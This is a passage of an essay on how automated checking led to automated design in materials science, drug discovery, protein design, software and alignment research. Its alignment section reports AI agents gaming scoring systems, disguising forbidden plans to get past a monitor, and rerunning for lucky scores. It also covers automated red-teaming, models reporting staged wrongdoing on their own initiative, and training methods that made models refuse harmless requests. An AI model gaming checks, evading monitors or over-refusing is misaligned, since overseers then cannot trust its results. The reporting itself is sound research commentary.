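The problem arose from how atoms can be arranged in a crystal. In an ordered crystal, magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own positions, while in a disordered one they are mixed at random across the same positions. The usual calculations need exactly one kind of atom in each position, so the database held only ordered crystals. A well-known disordered compound could therefore have an ordered version in the database that looked new.

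The X-ray check was meant to identify what the robots had made. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. Ordering the atoms usually adds some peaks, but tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the peaks from ordering them are too faint to be much use. The measured patterns therefore fit the known, disordered crystals as well as the predicted, ordered ones. Five of the claimed discoveries were probably lead compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

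In other cases the pattern did contain the answer. The predicted ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce a peak near 21.1°, and the sample had none. Its atomic spacing also gave it away. Magnesium oxide has a spacing of 4.2140 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter) and nickel oxide 4.1718. In a random mixture the spacing falls between the two, in proportion to the amount of nickel. The sample measured 4.2031, which gives a nickel share of

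(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26.

The ingredients had contained 25% nickel. The sample was almost certainly an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, which chemists have studied for years.

Leeman and colleagues went through the 36 products that the A-Lab's team had classed as more than half pure and found at least one problem with 35 of them:

- 24 showed no evidence of the predicted ordering.
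- 18 had a fit so poor that it proved nothing about the product.
- 8 had been fitted with a different structure from the predicted one.
- 3 were correctly identified but already known.

Automation explains only some of this. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated fitting was at "completely novice human level". But people had decided to count a half-pure sample as a success, far below the field's usual standard. They had also refitted some patterns by hand and accepted a disordered version of the target. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied that a person could certainly do a better analysis, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

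Szymanski and colleagues later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They analyzed the patterns again by hand, and reviewers checked the work. They now claim to have made 36 of 57 targets, which aren't the same 36 that the critics examined. Four more were inconclusive, and one was removed because it had been in the training data. So the robots probably did make most of their targets, counting disordered versions, but the corrected paper no longer claims discovery. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, still reports 41 new compounds from 58 attempts.

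The A-Lab's mistake matters more than an ordinary error in a paper because the lab also used its X-ray results to choose its next experiments. If a person misreads an X-ray pattern, one conclusion is wrong, but a closed loop also bases its next recipe on the error.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the best-known drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. Insilico chose the disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs scar and stiffen. Its software analyzed patient data and scientific text and ranked TNIK, a protein cancer researchers already knew, as the best target. Other software generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK's structure. Getting from the target to a candidate ready for final laboratory and animal tests took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical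 models* (2024).

Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* describes the phase 2a trial, which tested the drug for 12 weeks in a group of 71 patients in China. The trial measured lung function by forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the 17 who took a placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

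The difference is 118.7 mL. Combining the two intervals gives a rough margin of error of

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL,

so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 mL. The 60 mg group was also one of three on the drug, and singling out one group makes a lucky result more likely. The trial was mainly about safety, where the results were acceptable, though *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026) mentions rare liver problems. It was a good reason to run a larger trial. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from October 2026, still treats the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed.

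Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient in the larger trial had received a dose, and called it the first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Whether it was the first depends on how "driven by generative AI" is defined, since IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) dates the start of phase 3 for GB-0895, an antibody that Generate Biomedicines engineered with AI, to December 2025.

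Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is further along than either. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that in a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, against 14% for the existing drug Sotyktu. People disagree about how far it counts as an AI drug, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics simulations. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists no AI-discovered drug with full US approval as of October 2026.

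| Candidate | Disease | What AI contributed | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped design the molecule; target already proven | US decision due March 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Engineered the antibody; target already proven | Phase 3 |
| Rentosertib | Pulmonary fibrosis | Target and molecule | Phase 3 |
| REC-4881 | Inherited bowel polyps | Matched an existing molecule to the disease | Phase 1b/2; 43% median reduction in polyps |
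| VRG50635 | ALS | Identified the candidate | Failed early |

The two leading candidates in the table act on targets that other companies' drugs had already shown to matter in patients. AI has had less success with new biological ideas. PharmaVoice reported in July 2026 that Recursion, one of the field's largest companies, had cut back its pipeline after disappointing results for its lead drug. ProMarket argues that drugs fail because either the molecule or the biological hypothesis behind it is wrong, and that AI has largely solved the first problem but barely addressed the second.

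The trial statistics are consistent with this. Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds* cites an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, against 40% to 65% historically. Phase 1 mostly tests safety and how the body handles a drug. In phase 2, where a drug first has to help patients, about 40% succeeded, close to the usual rate. Few drugs had reached phase 2, so "largely solved" is too strong, but nothing yet suggests that AI picks better targets than people do. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will be the first large test of whether it does.

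### Why protein design moved faster

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Since 1994 researchers have tested programs that predict these shapes in a contest called CASP, held every two years. Laboratories that have just determined a structure by experiment hold it back while the contestants predict it from the sequence. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

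where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids predicted within 1 ångström of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 70%, 90%, 98% and 100% scores 89.5. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, about as accurate as many experiments.

Within three years, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built RFdiffusion by retraining its own prediction network to generate new protein shapes. A second network proposed a sequence for each shape, and AlphaFold predicted whether that sequence would fold as planned, so the group could discard most bad designs before making them. The group then tested 95 designs against each of five target proteins. About 19% attached to their target, roughly a hundred times the rate of the group's earlier method.

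Baker's group designed a protein with a new shape as early as 2003, so design was possible before accurate prediction. But in this case researchers reused the prediction network for design and checked the designs with another predictor. That is much stronger evidence that better prediction led to better design than the order of the dates is.

The training data came from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists have deposited structures since 1971. It held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, and researchers had worked out most of them slowly, one protein at a time. High-throughput screening contributed little to that collection. It was more useful for testing designs, especially with the earlier method, which produced so few working designs that researchers had to sort through tens of thousands.

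CASP's results were also easier to check than the A-Lab's, because CASP's organizers already knew the right structure from separate experiments, whereas the A-Lab had to work out what it had made from a pattern that several materials could produce. CASP's score was also close to what protein designers wanted, a molecule that folds and binds as intended. Drug developers, however, want patients to get better, and a molecule can bind perfectly to a protein that turns out not to matter to the disease. MedCity News reported that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company built on AlphaFold, had postponed its first human trials to the end of 2026.

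For small-molecule drugs, the influence of screening is harder to trace. Eve learned directly from its screens, but rentosertib's designers worked from TNIK's structure, and Insilico stresses that it didn't find the drug by "simply screening more compounds". Screening may still have helped indirectly, because programs that generate molecules often train on public databases of measured activity, which include some results from screens.

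### Disease, target and trial

People still choose the disease, and they influence the choice of target even when software does the ranking. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes how the filters in Insilico's search favored certain protein families, as well as targets for which chemists could probably find a small molecule new enough to patent. Patentability is a business requirement that could not have come from patient data.

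As design has become faster, deciding whether to start a trial has become a larger part of the work. Insilico Medicine says it now takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to naming a candidate. The 12-week trial of rentosertib took 14 months from the first enrollment to the last patient's final visit. The phase 3 trial is planned to include 320 patients, each taking part for 52 weeks. Insilico's managers had to decide whether results from 18 patients on one dose and 17 on a placebo justified the phase 3 trial, and regulators will have to decide whether its results justify selling the drug.

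## Automated evaluations and researchers in alignment

In drug discovery, more than 30 years passed between the first automated screens and the first patients to take a drug that software had designed. Alignment research went from automated testing to automated design in about four years. Researchers were using language models to write and run safety tests by 2022, and in 2026 AI agents began developing training methods meant to make other models safer.

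### Models that write tests and attack other models

Ethan Perez led two early papers on automated testing. One of them, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), automated red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier trained to recognize offensive text marked the answers. It found tens of thousands of offensive replies. The setup resembles fuzzing, with the classifier in place of the crash detector, but a classifier misjudges text far more often than an operating system misreports a crash. People had chosen offensive language as the problem to look for.

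*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) automated the writing of tests. To find out whether a model wants to avoid being shut down, for example, the researchers had a language model write statements that someone with that wish would agree or disagree with. Another model filtered out poor examples. The researchers then asked the model they were testing whether it would say each statement, and counted its answers.

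The paper presented 154 sets of questions made with methods like this one. Paid workers who checked samples agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. In these tests, larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them, a form of *sycophancy*. People still chose which behaviors to test, and they had to judge whether a model whose answers indicate it would resist shutdown would actually do so.

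### A run of Petri

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, tests how a model behaves in a given situation. An *auditor* model stages the situation, and a *judge* model scores the behavior of the *target*, the model being tested. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The table follows an example from Anthropic's release, a test of whether a model that discovers wrongdoing at a company will report it to outsiders on its own initiative.

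| Step | What the software does | What people decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the seed | Nothing yet | Which behavior to look for, and what situation might bring it out |
| Stage the scene | The auditor invents a company with documents and tools, then gives the target a routine task, such as summarizing files for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing is deep in the files. | How much freedom the target has, and whether the company's leaders are involved |
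| Hold the conversation | The auditor plays the users and the tools. It can also go back and try a different approach. | Which model acts as auditor |
| Score it | The judge rates the transcript on several scales, such as deception | What each scale measures |
| Review it | Petri brings the most worrying transcripts to the top | Whether the behavior was bad, what caused it and what to test next |

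Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Several models tried to report wrongdoing, and how often they did so depended heavily on how much freedom they had and whether the company's leaders were involved. Some models still tried to report it when researchers made the "wrongdoing" harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that they were partly following a familiar kind of story. The original scores could not have distinguished this from a commitment to preventing harm, so someone had to think of testing harmless cases.

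People also had to decide whether a model reporting wrongdoing counts as a failure. Anthropic considers such reporting generally inappropriate for current models, which often have incomplete information and misinterpret it, but accepts that reporting could in principle prevent serious harm.

Anthropic acknowledges that 111 scenarios miss many unusual cases and that using current AI models as auditors limits the tests. Its *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, and the current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170.

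The test scenarios can also look staged, which matters because some models recognize tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from real deployments. In audits for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, this raised the rate at which transcripts passed for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before.

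### Training a strong model with a weak one

Petri finds bad behavior but doesn't correct it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes *automated alignment researchers* (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and score alignment experiments by themselves. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one, as people may have to do with AI systems more capable than themselves.

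The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

(strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

For example, the weak model might get 60% of questions right, and the strong model might get 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% when the weak model trains it instead, it has gained 15 of those 20 percentage points, so the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

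Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and could submit answers for scoring without limit, so part of their lead came from a much larger search.

The agents also used the unlimited scoring to cheat. An agent could change one answer, resubmit, and tell from the new score which answer was right. On a task about judging computer programs, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak model's supervision. The researchers hadn't predicted any of the cheating they found, and when they tried to block it, the agents found new tricks.

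The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks that the agents hadn't used in their search, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, performance improved by half a point, within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method poorly, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

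People had chosen the problem, built the datasets and given each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and scored lower. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader set of problems. The agents had to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, one at a time:

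1. Four agents survey published research and write up the known methods.
2. Five other agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel. Each chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before training starts.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or learns from a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the code matches the paper.
4. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
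5. A separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents know the benchmarks' names but never see the test questions. A method that makes the model significantly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions is out.
6. The score goes on a shared leaderboard and the agents start again, for up to 48 hours or until progress stops.

The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure entirely hidden from the agents.

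For each visible benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4.

If a method fails to improve even one benchmark, its whole score is zero. Chen and colleagues report these best results:

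| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their demographic group | 60% |
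| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. Methods the researchers selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the trained models scored as safer on Petri in almost every comparison.

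This is design work in the basic sense, since the agents produced training methods that worked as intended. Most were variations on published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from 2023.

The scores' meaning depended on people, who chose the failures, the models and the rules, and inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended problems that lack such benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on those problems, an automated researcher's mistakes could mislead the people relying on it.

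### Agents against researchers

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

The comparison favors the agents because the researchers submitted their ideas without being able to test or revise them. This was a serious handicap because an idea that helped on two benchmarks but slightly hurt a third scored zero. After such a result, an agent could adjust the method and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to outscore the best human idea.

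The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 5 points, the winner would appear about 13 points better than it was. That is too small to explain the largest leads. On deception, the agents closed 82% by the paper's count, compared with the 20% Anthropic gives for the human researchers. But the best human idea and the agents' best method for deception were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure. The agents' advantage there probably came more from repeated testing than from a better starting idea.

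Chen and colleagues also compared 30 searches that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which shows that one more suggestion from an experienced researcher added little. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read a survey of research done mostly by people.

The result seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which human directions helped. This may be because Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, vague direction, whereas in most of the August study's guided searches all five agents received the same detailed proposal. Chen and colleagues did try giving five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks. The agents explored more widely at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better. The August agents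 also ran on a newer model and started with a survey of the field, so they may have needed less guidance.

### Benchmarks as targets

Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure, and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Three larger teams, each working on jailbreaks with a single benchmark, also raised their scores on that benchmark with almost no benefit on others. Some of their methods made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests.

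Even several benchmarks together are still a proxy. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit four deception methods from different points on the leaderboard. A method from the middle did about as well in the audit as the top method, so the score gains between them may reflect little real improvement in honesty, though four methods are too few to be sure.

The check on general abilities was also loose, disqualifying a method only if scores fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but no drop was large enough to disqualify a method. Such consistent drops still suggest a real loss of ability, even though the runs shared test questions and some used the same starting model.

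A further experiment used Petri itself as the target. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

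In this case, a specific testing tool built to find failures directly guided the design of a remedy, although the ability to propose remedies came from general progress in language models. The 65% comes from the same kind of audit on which the agent was trying to improve results, so it probably overstates the improvement in everyday behavior.

People also had to anticipate side effects in a similar week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter open model. One submission scored 48 on the combined safety measure, more than twice the best accepted score of about 22, but the evaluator rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had added that check in advance because refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe.

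### What the agents did to cheat

An automated monitor read the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Some fit more than one category:

- In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, it created training data that imitated a benchmark's format.
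- In 8, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. Agents now had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could no longer use one of the tricks from the April study, which was to change one answer at a time.

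The true rate could be higher than 2.4%. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and several described their intentions openly in the reasoning the monitor read. Claude Opus 4.8 also both ran the agents and did the monitor's final review, so the monitor may share the agents' blind spots.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

These studies tested agents on problems that people had prepared. For its ordinary work, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

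*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic rated AI's role in its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

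By August, Claude led an estimated 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous. Claude both gathered the evidence and graded it, so a tendency to overrate its own contribution could affect the whole result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures.

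The 26% covers AI development in general, so it doesn't show how much alignment research Claude leads. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. The company calls this figure conservative, and safety research often needs less computing power than training a new model.

METR followed with an outside assessment on November 5, which concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't easily check how METR weighed it.

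There is less evidence on research judgment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article says the test measured whether Claude could pick a better step than the researcher, but then gives the 51% as how often Claude matched the researcher's judgment. If the score counts better choices, Claude had moved ahead of the researchers by April. If it counts matches, the rise shows only that Claude agreed with them more often, and the researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed among themselves.

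## What the cases share and where they differ

Alignment research went from automated tests to automated design in about four years, while the older fields took decades. The table compares those fields. Proteins have their own column because protein designers have a much better checker than other drug developers.

| | Security flaws | Programs | Proofs | Drugs | Proteins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
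| Checker | A crash | A test suite | A proof assistant | An assay | Measured structures, and software trained on them |
| Cost of a check | A fraction of a second | Little to run, but people write most of the tests | Little to run, but until 2026 a formal proof took weeks to years to write | Little per compound | Little for a predicted structure, far more for a measured one |
| What it misses | Wrong output; repairs that break something else | Poor structure; requirements nobody wrote down | Whether the statement means what it should; whether anyone understands the proof | Whether the target matters in the disease | Whether the protein helps a patient |
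| When a wrong pass comes to light | Often years later | At review, or when somebody changes the code | When an expert reads the statement | In human trials, years later | When a laboratory makes and tests the protein |
| Checking automated | 1988 | 2007 for generated tests; running tests is older | By 1970 | From the late 1980s | Predictions scored from 1994; accurate predictor in 2020 |
| Design automated | 2016 for purpose-built programs, 2025 for real software | 2022 for completing lines, 2025–26 for whole changes | 1956 for simple theorems, 2024 for contest problems, 2026 for famous ones | 2020s | First new shape in 2003, much higher success rates by 2023 |
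| What people still decide | Which findings matter; whether to accept a patch | What to build; whether to merge it | Which problems and definitions matter | Disease, target, whether to start a trial | What the protein should do |

These fields differ much more in how long an error can go unnoticed after passing a check than in the cost of the check, since testing one more compound is cheap too. A protein designer learns whether a protein binds as soon as a laboratory tests it, while a drug developer may need years to learn that a compound hit the wrong target. Security flaws don't fit this pattern well, because they can stay hidden for years and yet machines now write patches for them. Reviewers do, however, reject many of the patches that pass the automatic checks.

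### What the dates show

Automated checking began up to 37 years earlier in mathematics than in software. Yet machines became good at finding proofs, writing programs and patching real software all between 2024 and 2026. If automated checking led to automated design after a typical delay, mathematics should have been far ahead. A common cause fits the dates better, and one candidate is language models that could write both code and mathematics, which had arrived shortly before.

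Mathematics doesn't follow the expected order, since the Logic Theorist found simple proofs in 1956, before proof assistants existed. Work on proteins suggests that the common cause is somewhat broader than language models, because AlphaFold and RFdiffusion are different kinds of neural network from the same period of progress in machine learning.

Developers trained language models partly on checkers' results, so this is a weaker case against checkers than it would be if the models had developed independently of them. Wei equates being able to verify solutions with being able to create an environment for reinforcement learning. A checker that people built for their own use can therefore be used to train a model once a suitable one exists, which would explain both the long wait and the sudden change.

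Lean can give feedback on individual steps as well as on a whole proof. If a 50-step proof goes wrong at step 31, a single mark for the whole proof counts against all 50 steps, including the 30 good ones. Kim (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used Lean to mark the sound steps and the earliest failing one, and used those marks in training. The extra detail may not be essential, since *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) found simple pass-or-fail rewards sufficient for efficient training.

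The most defensible causal claim is that good checkers helped determine how soon general-purpose models became good at design, and in which fields. Checkers were not enough to produce automated design, since mathematicians had good ones long before they had useful provers. They weren't strictly necessary either, since systems that wrote ordinary prose did as well at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad as systems that used Lean.

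Even that has exceptions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the original technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could measure their progress and ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the original technique's gain. One technique is a small sample, and training experiments give feedback much more slowly than Lean does, but the result shows that a measurable goal doesn't guarantee a good design.

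### Tools, training signals and backlogs

The best-documented way that automated checks have helped AI write proofs and programs is by providing a training signal. AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean accepted, and DeepSeek trained its model on programs that passed tests. There is no comparable evidence that models learned to write patches from crash reports, though models that learned programming from other tests could apply that skill to security.

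Training a model on a checker's scores can also teach it to exploit the checker's gaps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this problem in systems that prove programs correct. If the model also writes the specification (the statement of what the program should do), it can write one so weak that almost any program satisfies it. A valid proof is then little evidence that the program works.

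Reusing tools and data mattered most for proteins, where software for predicting their shapes became the basis of software for designing new ones. Reuse also helped with security flaws, because the inputs that exposed them became tests for the patches. There is little evidence that it helped with small-molecule drugs. Even where reuse clearly helped, much of the material came from people, who had measured the protein structures and written the software tests that automation then made more useful.

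Backlogs put pressure on the next step, but that pressure doesn't always lead to automation. The best data come from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, who followed software work at 718 companies. After a company adopted AI coding agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code, but completed work did not rise significantly. Code review took longer, and reviewers asked for more revisions.

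In November, Chen and Stratton updated the study with data through August 2026. According to Chris Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the update found that lines of code rose by 44% and completed tasks by 13.7%, a borderline result. The August version had ruled out gains above 12%, so the estimate is still changing. The time from submitting a change to getting approval rose by 56%.

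The companies responded mainly by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. About 79% of the companies had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. In 83% of cases, the reviewer already knew the code, so a company can't easily clear the backlog by hiring.

Laboratory science has a similar backlog. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) summarizes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that included a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK. They reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, but nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that AI helped less in the laboratory. Having more ideas to test gives laboratories a reason to automate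 experiments, but it doesn't make cells grow faster or provide a robot that can do the work.

### Amdahl's formula

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave a simple rule in 1967 for how much a computer gains from extra processors when only part of a program can use them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same rule to work with AI. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by

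1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose AI takes over 80% of a project and does it ten times faster. The project then speeds up by 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times. If the automated part becomes instant, s/k disappears and the limit is

1 / (1 − s) = 1 / 0.2 = 5.

Automating 99% instead would allow a hundredfold speedup. The last few percent matter so much because they eventually take up all the remaining time.

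This also explains why backlogs get so much attention. Before any automation, doubling the speed of the last fifth of the project would make the whole project only 1.11 times as fast. Once the other four fifths are instant, the same improvement doubles the speed of the whole project.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a gap of this kind among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete tools and agents that work alongside a developer together raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 140%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Agents that work on their own brought the gain in commits to 180%. By Amdahl's formula, a 2.4-fold increase in commits would raise releases by 30% if producing commits made up about 40% of the work behind a release:

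1 / (0.6 + 0.4/2.4) ≈ 1.30.

The 40% is a rough inference, because commits vary in size and AI may affect other stages too. The number of releases may also overstate the value of the new software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

### Tasks that can't replace each other

Amdahl's formula assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Economists relax that assumption with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. σ is zero if no substitution is possible, and above zero if, for example, a thousand extra candidate drugs could partly make up for a poorly chosen disease target.

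Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that σ is probably below 1, so tasks are poor substitutes and the weakest links limit the total. Suppose machines do a share s of the tasks in unlimited quantity, and the people who used to do them move to the rest. The model then implies that output can grow by a factor of at most

(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's limit. With 80% of tasks automated, the limit is 5 at σ = 0, about 8.6 at σ = 0.25 and 25 at σ = 0.5, and it grows without bound as σ approaches 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ between AI's output and human effort in software is 0.25. Their model has a different structure, so the 8.6 is only an illustration, but a σ this low suggests that extra code is a poor substitute for review.

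Aghion and colleagues apply the same model to research. If automation stops at some share of research tasks, the output of ideas comes to depend on the number of researchers, however many computers they have. But if machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and research can keep accelerating. Charles Jones, one of those colleagues, gives an example of weak links in *AI and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

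Automating new tasks seems to have mattered more in the past than making machines faster at old ones. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that 87% of the growth in US business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, even with machines improving as they did. The estimate is preliminary, and the list of automated tasks came from queries to ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic". But it fits what happened in drug screening, where robots tested compounds much faster while people still chose the targets.

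People aren't the only scarce input. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace is uncertain, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers would have to work to produce a doubling:

1. Larger training runs also contribute to progress. If they don't speed up, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast.
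2. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Each step depends on a rough assumption, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. But if it is about right, researchers can work ten times faster while progress only doubles in speed.

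### When the work itself changes

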